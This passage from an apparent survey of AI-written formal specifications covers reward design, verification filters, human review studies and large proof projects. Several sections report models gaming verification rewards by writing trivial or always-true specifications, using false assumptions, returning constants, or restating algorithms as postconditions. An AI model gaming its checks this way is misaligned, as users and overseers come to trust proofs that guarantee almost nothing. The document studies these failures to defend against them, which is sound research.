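| Run the postcondition on examples (DeCon) | No | Yes, for the examples | No | If an example covers it | The user's examples |
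| Prove tests from the contract | Yes, for the tested inputs | With tests that should fail | Yes, but too wide only with tests that should fail | If a test covers it | The tests, if the model did not write them |
| Write it in two languages | If the error appears in only one | If the error appears in only one | If the error appears in only one | If the error appears in only one | None |
| Compare it with the request by clause (VeriGen-C) | Mainly if almost empty | If the model notices a contradiction | If the model notices a contradiction | Only if the model reads the request correctly this time | None |

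## Training models to write specifications

Training can make a model write better specifications, while checks can reject bad ones after they are written. Training needs a reward, a score that a program can compute for each answer. When the specification is fixed, a verifier can compute this reward easily and exactly by checking whether the code meets the specification. But if the model also writes the specification, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write one that requires little of the code.

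### The reward problem

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a model must write a specification, code and proof for a function that returns the maximum of a non-empty list. The table compares two rewards for this task, using made-up probabilities of finding a proof. Both rewards are 0 without a proof. With a proof, the first is 1, and the second is 0.5 plus up to 0.5 for the strength of the postcondition. Strength is the share of the wrong results 3, 14 and 100 that the postcondition rejects for the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

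| Postcondition | Chance of a proof | Wrong results rejected | Average reward, proof only | Average reward, proof and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 100% | 0 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weak: no element exceeds the result | 90% | 1 of 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Full: the result is also in the list | 70% | 3 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the first reward, the always-true postcondition does best. If every answer in a group has a proof, all the scores are equal and training does not favour fuller specifications. If some proofs fail, they are more likely to be the ones for fuller specifications, so training makes those specifications rarer.

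The strength term reverses the ranking only because the model can usually complete the full proof. If the model completed that proof 40% of the time, the full postcondition would score 0.40 on average, lower than a postcondition that requires nothing.

### A filter for verified programs

In *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), one model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the specification, the code and the proof. It translated Dafny programs into Verus, for which few examples existed, and translations that passed the verifier became examples in later prompts. The model's weights never changed, but a bad translation that passed could still influence later ones.

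The system therefore filters the verified translations in three ways:

- Fixed rules reject known tricks, such as assuming something false.
- A model compares the translation with the original Dafny program.
- Another model tries to meet the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts the trivial program, the system discards the translation.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the process on 100 programs without the filter. The model first used a false assumption in one program, and after that example entered the prompts, it soon did so in every program. When the researchers blocked this trick, the model began using others, including trivial specifications and a setting that permits infinite loops.

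With the filter, AlphaVerus translated 247 of 562 programs. The researchers then used the collected examples to prompt models on new tasks with human-written specifications. With these examples and a search for repairs, Llama solved 32.9% of the HumanEval tasks within 256 attempts, compared with 11.8% without either. The examples also helped other models, raising GPT-4o from 27.1% to 37.7%. These tests measure code and proofs, so they do not show whether the models got better at writing specifications. The evidence that the translations are faithful comes from another model's comparison with the original Dafny programs, which is not possible for a new request that has no original.

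### Rewarding specifications stronger than a reference

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. The model could not change the program to suit its specification, but it could still write a specification that required little of the program. When the reward depended only on syntax and verification, the verification rate rose while the quality of the specifications fell. The model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones.

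The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The reward required Dafny to prove the two of VERINA's four implications that rule out overly narrow preconditions and overly weak postconditions. It slightly lowered the verification rate but stopped the fall in quality.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to 300 programs that each combined several functions, which made them harder than the training programs. The table shows results from single attempts by their largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

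| Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 14.0% | 7.7% |

The gains carried over, although most attempts still failed. The reference specifications are the weak point, because Claude wrote them and no person checked each one. The trained model sometimes improved on them, but the reward did not require it to.

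### Rewarding the rejection of wrong results

Huang and colleagues give an example of a weak reference postcondition. The method should report whether a list contains an item with a given name, but the postcondition requires only that the item be in the list when the method answers yes. A method that always answers no would therefore satisfy it.

A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added a postcondition that the answer must be "yes" if the first item matches. The resulting specification was stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, but it still allowed an incorrect "no" when the match came later. It rejected five of eight wrong results.

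SpecRL, Huang and colleagues' system, uses wrong results instead of the reference. It creates them by running the existing code on chosen inputs and changing the outputs. Half of the maximum reward depends on the share of these wrong results that the specification rejects, and is given only if the specification verifies. For the item search, the model trained this way wrote a specification that requires a yes exactly when a match exists, which rejected all eight wrong results.

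SpecRL gives a reward of zero to any specification whose postcondition is always true. Otherwise, such a specification would earn 0.5 for a successful proof, more than a meaningful specification whose proof fails. Any answer that changes the code or adds an assumption also earns zero.

The table shows single attempts by models with 7 billion parameters on 232 combined programs, which none of them had seen in reinforcement learning.

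| Training | Verified | Wrong results rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| SpecRL | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

Stronger specifications also helped verification, because Dafny uses a method's contract to verify its callers. The gains carried over to a second benchmark, where the verification rate rose from 22.4% to 26.4%.

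Both parts of the reward mattered. In a smaller model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong results lowered the rejection rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification raised the rejection rate to 29.4%, but the model then verified fewer programs than it had before reinforcement learning.

SpecRL takes its evidence from the code, so that evidence is useful only if the code is correct. The shop's faulty method charges 90 for an order of 100. If SpecRL changed that output to 100, the correct price, it would reward the model for writing a specification that rejects 100. When the model has also written the code, this reward could teach it to repeat its own misreading in the specification.

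### Self-play with a verifier

Self-play avoids the question of whether a specification matches the user's request, because there is no request. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), one model, the proposer, invents specifications in Verus. Another, the solver, makes ten attempts to write code and a proof for each. Training then uses only the solutions that Verus accepts.

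The proposer receives no reward for successful proofs, so it has no direct incentive to write weak specifications. Its prompt includes earlier specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and instructions to write new ones at four difficulty levels, from easy to impossible.

The researchers trained a solver with 3 billion parameters, starting from 274 specifications translated from Dafny. The table gives the solver's pass@1, where a program passes if Verus accepts it. The training did not include the MBPP and HumanEval tasks.

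| Training | Original 274 tasks | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified solutions to the original tasks | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Proposed tasks added | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Proposed tasks added, solutions not verified | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Practice on invented specifications therefore improved performance on new tasks, but only when the verifier filtered the solutions. All three test sets measure how well a model writes code and proofs for a supplied specification. Wilf and colleagues did not test whether either model could turn a request into a faithful specification.

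The proposed specifications can also be poor practice problems for the solver. Before the solver tries one, Verus checks only that it is well formed. A specification with contradictory preconditions could pass this check, and the solver could then satisfy it with any code.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports Dafny experiments in which some supplied postconditions were so weak that programs returning a constant earned the full reward. Other specifications included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model returned that function's result. Partial credit caused a milder problem, as the model drifted toward standard templates that passed the build checks but did not verify.

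### Learning from requests and tests

*AuXSpec* trains models to write Lean specifications from requests. Each specification has two versions of the postcondition, one for proofs and one that can be run on test cases. The tests use results from existing solutions, so part of the evidence comes from outside the model. Other language models judge whether the specification captures the request.

An answer's reward depends on the first check it fails:

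| First check failed | Reward |
|---|---|
| Required format | 0 |
| Compilation | 0.1 |
| Running the tests | 0.2 |
| Using the original test cases | 0.1 |
| Stating what is correct without restating an algorithm | 0.1 |
| Overall quality | 0.4 |
| None | 1 |

The fifth check blocks another shortcut, in which a model puts a whole solution method into the postcondition. A proof would then show only that the code agrees with that method. Such answers receive a deliberately low reward. When the researchers replayed their training runs with a reward of 0.3, these answers scored above average in groups where no answer passed every check, so training would have encouraged them.

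The table shows how often a single specification passed on the researchers' own test set and on VERINA, with test cases in the prompt.

| Model | AuXSpec's test set | VERINA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| After imitating examples | 18.7% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, for comparison | 57.7% | 86.2% |

Without test cases in the prompt, the trained model still scored 84.5% on VERINA, compared with 77.8% for Claude Opus 5. The gains therefore carried over to a benchmark with different problems and human-checked references, though both benchmarks consist of small programming tasks in Lean. Imitation lowered the models' scores on general tests of mathematics, science and coding, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed these losses, recovering about half or more of each.

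The researchers reviewed 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks and found errors in 10, all in the preconditions. They also reviewed the 300 problems in their test set, whose specifications other models had written. In nine of these, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding.

### Two systems named SpecCoder

Two unrelated groups published systems named SpecCoder in 2026. The July system writes executable checks inside a program, while the September system writes an analysis in ordinary language before the code.

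#### Checks inside the program

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes the July system. In one example, a program merges overlapping intervals, which requires sorting them by starting point. A faulty version sorts by end point and merges [10, 20] and [1, 100] into [10, 100] instead of [1, 100]. A check right after the sorting step would detect that the starting points are out of order, which also locates the fault.

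The training data start from human-written programs that pass more than 30 tests. A language model makes mutants of each program, and a teacher model writes the checks. The system keeps an annotated program only if every check holds whenever a run of the correct program reaches it. Each check must also catch at least 90% of the mutants it could be expected to catch.

Smaller models then learn to imitate the results. Some training examples pair faulty code with correct checks, so that a model learns to specify what code should do rather than describe what it does.

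Le-Anh and colleagues trained on LeetCode-style problems and tested on 150 problems from Codeforces, another programming site. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Internal checks: hold on correct code | Internal checks: catch mutants | Postconditions: hold on correct code | Postconditions: catch mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28% → 44% | 17% → 78% | 54% → 54% | 32% → 70% |
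| 14B | 52% → 65% | 20% → 77% | 58% → 65% | 19% → 66% |
| 32B | 63% → 81% | 26% → 68% | 77% → 90% | 24% → 46% |

Training mainly made the conditions stronger. Many were still wrong, and more than half of the smallest model's internal checks failed on correct code. Training also improved performance on a different task, judging whether a program is correct. The correlation between the 14B model's judgments and the truth rose from 0.28 to 0.38, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

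The evidence that the specifications are faithful comes from tests, human-written programs and mutants generated by another model. But the main evaluation also gave the model a correct program to annotate, and a model that writes its own code has no guarantee that the code is correct.

#### Analyses before the code

*SpecCoder* (September) teaches a model to analyse a request under seven headings, including input requirements, output requirements and edge cases, before it writes code. GPT-4o wrote the training analyses, much as GPT-4o-mini wrote the training contracts for CG². *SpecCoder* kept an analysis only if its program passed every test and another model judged the analysis complete and consistent with the code.

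Reinforcement learning then trains the model on two tasks. In the first, it writes an analysis and a program. In the second, it chooses which of two programs better satisfies the request, and its choice is graded against test results.

The reward barely depends on the analysis. In the writing task, 0.6 of the maximum reward of 1.0 comes from passing tests, 0.2 from compiling and 0.2 from following the format. Leaving out the analysis lowers the reward by only 0.05, and no part of the reward measures whether the analysis is faithful. A model could therefore learn to write better code while still writing poor analyses.

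The table compares pass@1 for the untrained model, SpecCoder and FixAudit. All three use the same 7-billion-parameter model. FixAudit trains on program execution, repair and test writing instead of analyses. Only xCodeEval was absent from the training data.

| Benchmark | Untrained | FixAudit | SpecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 16.6% | 18.4% | 18.6% |
| CodeContests | 3.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| xCodeEval | 10.0% | 14.3% | 14.7% |

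SpecCoder's gain carried over to xCodeEval, which also consists of competitive-programming problems. But FixAudit did almost as well on all three benchmarks, so the gain in pass@1 is weak evidence that learning to write specifications caused the improvement.

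## What people check, and how this is used in practice

Automatic checks can show that a specification is weak or contradictory, but they can't determine which task the user meant. Under Dai and colleagues' definition, a correct specification for an ambiguous request captures the meaning the user has in mind. A common proposal is therefore for the model to write the specification, the code and the proof, and for a person to read only the specification.

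### The case for reading only the specification

A specification is often much shorter than the program. In the Dafny method that finds the maximum, the conditions take three lines and the body takes ten, including the invariants. The conditions also list everything the proof guarantees in one place, so a reader doesn't have to follow the loop.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense in a proof, he argues, because the proof checker will reject it. This argument doesn't extend to specifications, which the checker can accept even when they are wrong.

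Lahiri adds that many developers now accept generated code with little or no review, so a specification may be the only thing they are willing to read. He suggests shortening it further with class invariants, which are conditions on a whole data structure. One good invariant can replace hundreds of conditions on single functions.

Short specifications can still be hard to judge. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for a Dafny method that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require every shared element to appear in the result.

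A specification also isn't always shorter than the code, as the one-line Django fix in *SWE-Proof* showed. Most of the faulty specifications in that study omitted behaviour, and a reader can notice an omission only if they already know what the specification should include.

### Asking the user about particular cases

Lahiri calls the translation of a user's informal request into checkable statements "intent formalization". These statements can be single tests, full contracts, or programs in a special-purpose language from which a tool generates the code. He proposes starting with the cases where different readings of the request give different results, since these most need the user's attention.

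TiCoder, a system he helped develop, does this with tests:

1. A model writes several candidate programs for the request.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates return different results, and turns them into tests.
3. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each test.
4. The system discards the candidates that contradict the answers.

For a function that returns the shared elements of two lists, a user might be shown a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2], and asked whether that result is correct. By answering "no", the user establishes that each shared element should appear only once, without having to read a postcondition.

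In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84% and reduced their mental effort. The study was small and used benchmark tasks.

The method depends on the candidates disagreeing. If every candidate treats "over 100" as including 100, they all charge 90 for an order of 100, and there is no disagreement for the system to ask about. Lahiri also notes that generating enough different candidates becomes expensive for larger programs.

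### How well programmers judge postconditions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested the proposal more directly. They asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge postconditions that models had written for Endres and colleagues' study. The experiment used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition.

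Each participant judged ten postconditions. For each one, they saw the function, its description and the postcondition, sometimes with a comment explaining the postcondition. They were told to assume the code was correct. The table shows how often they judged the postconditions correctly, overall and for three of the functions.

| Function | Correct postcondition | Incorrect postcondition |
|---|---|---|
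| All 26 | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Shared elements of two lists | 92.3% | 10.0% |
| Whether any two numbers in a list are close | 76.9% | 17.6% |
| Matching parentheses | 18.2% | 82.4% |

Participants accepted about half of the incorrect postconditions. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right, and more experienced programmers did no better.

The incorrect postcondition for shared elements kept duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it rejected the correct result, [1], because that didn't match [1, 1]. Only one participant in ten noticed the error.

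These rates would make review a weak filter. Suppose 20% of specifications are wrong and a reviewer accepts 73.9% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted specifications, 14.7% would still be wrong, and the reviewer would have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

#### Which faults the study measured

In this study, a postcondition is incorrect if it rejects a correct result, which means it is too strict. A verifier often exposes this fault. Postconditions that are too weak are more dangerous, but the study counted them as correct. For example, the postcondition it counted as correct for finding shared elements accepts an empty list even when the input lists have elements in common.

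Participants rated how completely each postcondition described the function. Among the correct postconditions, those that caught more mutants tended to get higher ratings, though the correlation was only 0.18. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but the correlation is too weak for a reviewer's rating to be much help in judging how complete any single specification is.

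#### Explanations and examples

Comments in ordinary language did not help overall. When a comment left out part of what the postcondition required, participants were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% without a comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with comments that matched the postcondition exactly. Participants were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none. A model that summarises its specification for the user could therefore make the user more confident without making the review more accurate.

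Careful reasoning may help more. Participants spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds when they missed one. Ten other programmers judged five of the functions while explaining their reasoning aloud. They got 39 of 50 answers right (78%), compared with the roughly 56% that the survey results for the same functions would predict. The group was small, and everyone in it had exact comments.

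In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged a postcondition incorrect, they had worked through an example that the postcondition would fail. TiCoder provides such examples, which may partly explain its better results. It is easier to tell whether [2, 2] is the right answer than whether a rule is right for every pair of lists. Kaufman and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which verified assertions improved programmers' understanding of code, though understanding a program differs from finding a fault in its specification.

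The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to see, and reviewers may look less carefully if they rarely find one.

### One property for 123 libraries

People don't have to review a new specification for every program if the same property applies to all of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such a project with the formal-methods company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

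The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test passes large numbers of generated inputs to a library and watches for crashes. The researchers converted existing fuzz tests into theorems automatically, so Claude wrote the proofs but did not decide what to prove. For a fuzz test *H*, compiled together with the library it tests, the theorem is roughly:

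for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, running *H* on *x* ends normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project proved 239 theorems, one for each entry point. Each theorem establishes that the entry point ends normally, which means without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The proof for one program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof assistant Rocq checks the proofs, so no one needs to review them by hand, which would be impossible at this length.

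While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

#### What the proofs leave out

The proofs apply only to the tested entry points and to inputs below 64 MB. They also depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. OpenNET lists problems the model does not cover, including those caused by concurrent threads, libraries loaded at run time, and faulty hardware.

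Because the proofs are about compiled code, they do not depend on the compiler being correct. But they only cover code compiled for RISC-V, a less common processor design than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, though Leip notes that x86 is harder to model. The RISC-V limit may therefore be temporary.

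### General and task-specific properties

The theorem for the libraries hardly depends on what each library does, so people can define a crash once, check that definition carefully, and apply it to thousands of programs. The fuzz tests add some task-specific content, because a failed assertion also violates the theorem and a developer may have written assertions about the right result.

Checking such a general property does little to show whether a program does its job. A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would never crash. The method that returns the first element of a non-empty list instead of the largest doesn't crash either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

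Some tasks fall between the two, because people have already described the required behaviour for another purpose:

- **A published standard.** Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data-compression format, follows the published standard for it. In a cryptography project that Vaughan (2026) summarises, the human supervisor wrote no code or proofs but compared the specifications with published standards.
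- **An existing program.** Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating Rocq code into Lean. The tool derives a theorem from the original code that any valid translation must satisfy. People can check the tool once instead of checking a specification for every translation, though a correct translation will also reproduce any mistakes in the original.

People can also test a specification against an existing program. Anthropic's project produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. This comparison gives evidence that the formal description matches CPython's behavior, which the proof alone could not show.

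A new function for one shop's discounts has no published standard or earlier version to check it against, so someone has to state what it should do. The next function will need its own statement.

### Approving the intent before the code exists

Microsoft Research and GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, developed PDD Kit, a prototype for task-specific requirements. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) warn in *PDD Kit* about "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own formal specification and proves something that rules out almost nothing. They consider a proof of the wrong specification worse than no proof because it looks like assurance.

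The process moves most of the human review to before the code exists:

1. The team describes what it wants in ordinary language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens."
2. A planning agent reads the existing code and asks the questions that a careful reviewer would ask.
3. The agent records the answers in a document called the intent artifact, which also marks what the proof will have to take on trust. Two reviewers must approve it.
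4. The requirements that can be formalised become Verus postconditions. Tests cover the rest, such as the behaviour of an outside cryptography library.
5. The coding agent writes the program, and Verus checks the proof. A language model also looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent.
6. The team receives the code with a record of which results rest on proofs and which on tests.

If the specification contradicts itself, the system returns the question to the team instead of letting the agent choose an answer.

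The rule about admin tokens shows why the questions matter. A direct translation might be:

```
ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
```

A function that never issues an admin token satisfies this postcondition. The team also has to decide whether every admin account should get one, and perhaps what happens when an account is suspended. If the intent artifact includes these answers, a later check can compare the postconditions with them.

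Reviewers approve the intent first, so they cannot copy their expectations from faulty code. But the document they approve is in ordinary language, and users need no background in formal methods, so they could miss a mistake in its translation into Verus. The check for gaps relies on another model to detect such a mistake.

A second reviewer may also help less than expected, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases, as Knight and Leveson's students did. If two people each accept 51% of wrong specifications and their mistakes are independent, they will both accept 26% of them. But 90% of participants accepted the shared-elements postcondition, so even two independent reviewers would both accept it 81% of the time. PDD Kit's reviewers may do better because they read plain statements instead of Python assertions, but the developers' diagram of how the kit shifts people's time is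 illustrative and not based on measurements.

### When the person writes the specification

The person can also write the specification instead of the model. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents a language in which programmers write only specifications. A conventional program translates each specification into Dafny. A language model then writes the code and the proofs, but it can't change the translated specification.

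Djinnlang accepts a function only if the model can prove that the specification allows exactly one result for every valid input. This combines two requirements. The first, that no input has two allowed results, is the same condition that DafnyCert checks. The second is that every valid input has at least one allowed result:

P(*x*) ⇒ there is some *y* for which Q(*x*, *y*)

If the programmer leaves out a necessary condition, the first proof fails. If two conditions contradict each other, the second proof fails.

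Henniger and colleagues therefore encourage programmers to repeat themselves. The shop's owner could write the discount rule and add one example:

```
func price(total: int) -> p: int
requires total >= 0:
    if total >= 100:
        p = total - 10
    else:
        p = total
    total = 100 => p = 100
```

The rule gives a price of 90 for an order of 100, but the last line requires a price of 100. No price satisfies both, so Djinnlang rejects the specification before any code runs. Without that line, the specification would be unambiguous but still contain the mistake.

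The arrangement prevents a model from putting the same misreading into the specification and the code, because the model never interprets an informal request. But it gives the programmer more work. The lines of the specification look like ordinary code but are conditions that all hold at once, which Henniger and colleagues acknowledge can mislead readers. Programmers may also ask a model to help write the specification, which brings the original problem back.

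Even an unambiguous specification does not limit running time, so the model could write code that is very slow on certain inputs. The specification also does not protect against a bug in the verifier.

### What "formally verified" means

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to say that certain properties of a piece of software have been verified, instead of calling the software "formally verified", so that readers can ask which properties. Under this rule, people would say that the 123 libraries have proofs that certain entry points do not crash, instead of calling them "verified libraries".

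The older phrase caused less trouble when proofs were rare. Readers assumed that the developers of CompCert, a verified compiler, or seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had not proved something trivial. The developers' reputations were at stake, and other researchers reviewed and built on their work. Both systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software described as verified a thousandfold, far more than people can examine in the same way.

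He also points out that people can judge a failed test more easily than a successful proof. A bug report shows one input and one wrong result, while a proof is a claim about every input, and a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the verifier can undermine all of it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes a fault outside the proof. Fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

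Proof attempts can still help find bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 formalised part of Anthropic's own software after a couple of short prompts, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus regard the bugs as real but argue that such a run does not yet show that the code is correct. A developer could confirm each bug, but correctness would depend on a specification that someone still had to judge.

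Keles doubts that every part of a program can have such a specification. A database has a fairly precise job, but a user interface also depends on taste and on what its users expect. People can prove some properties of an interface, such as that a button never crashes the program, but he does not think an interface has a single definition of correctness.
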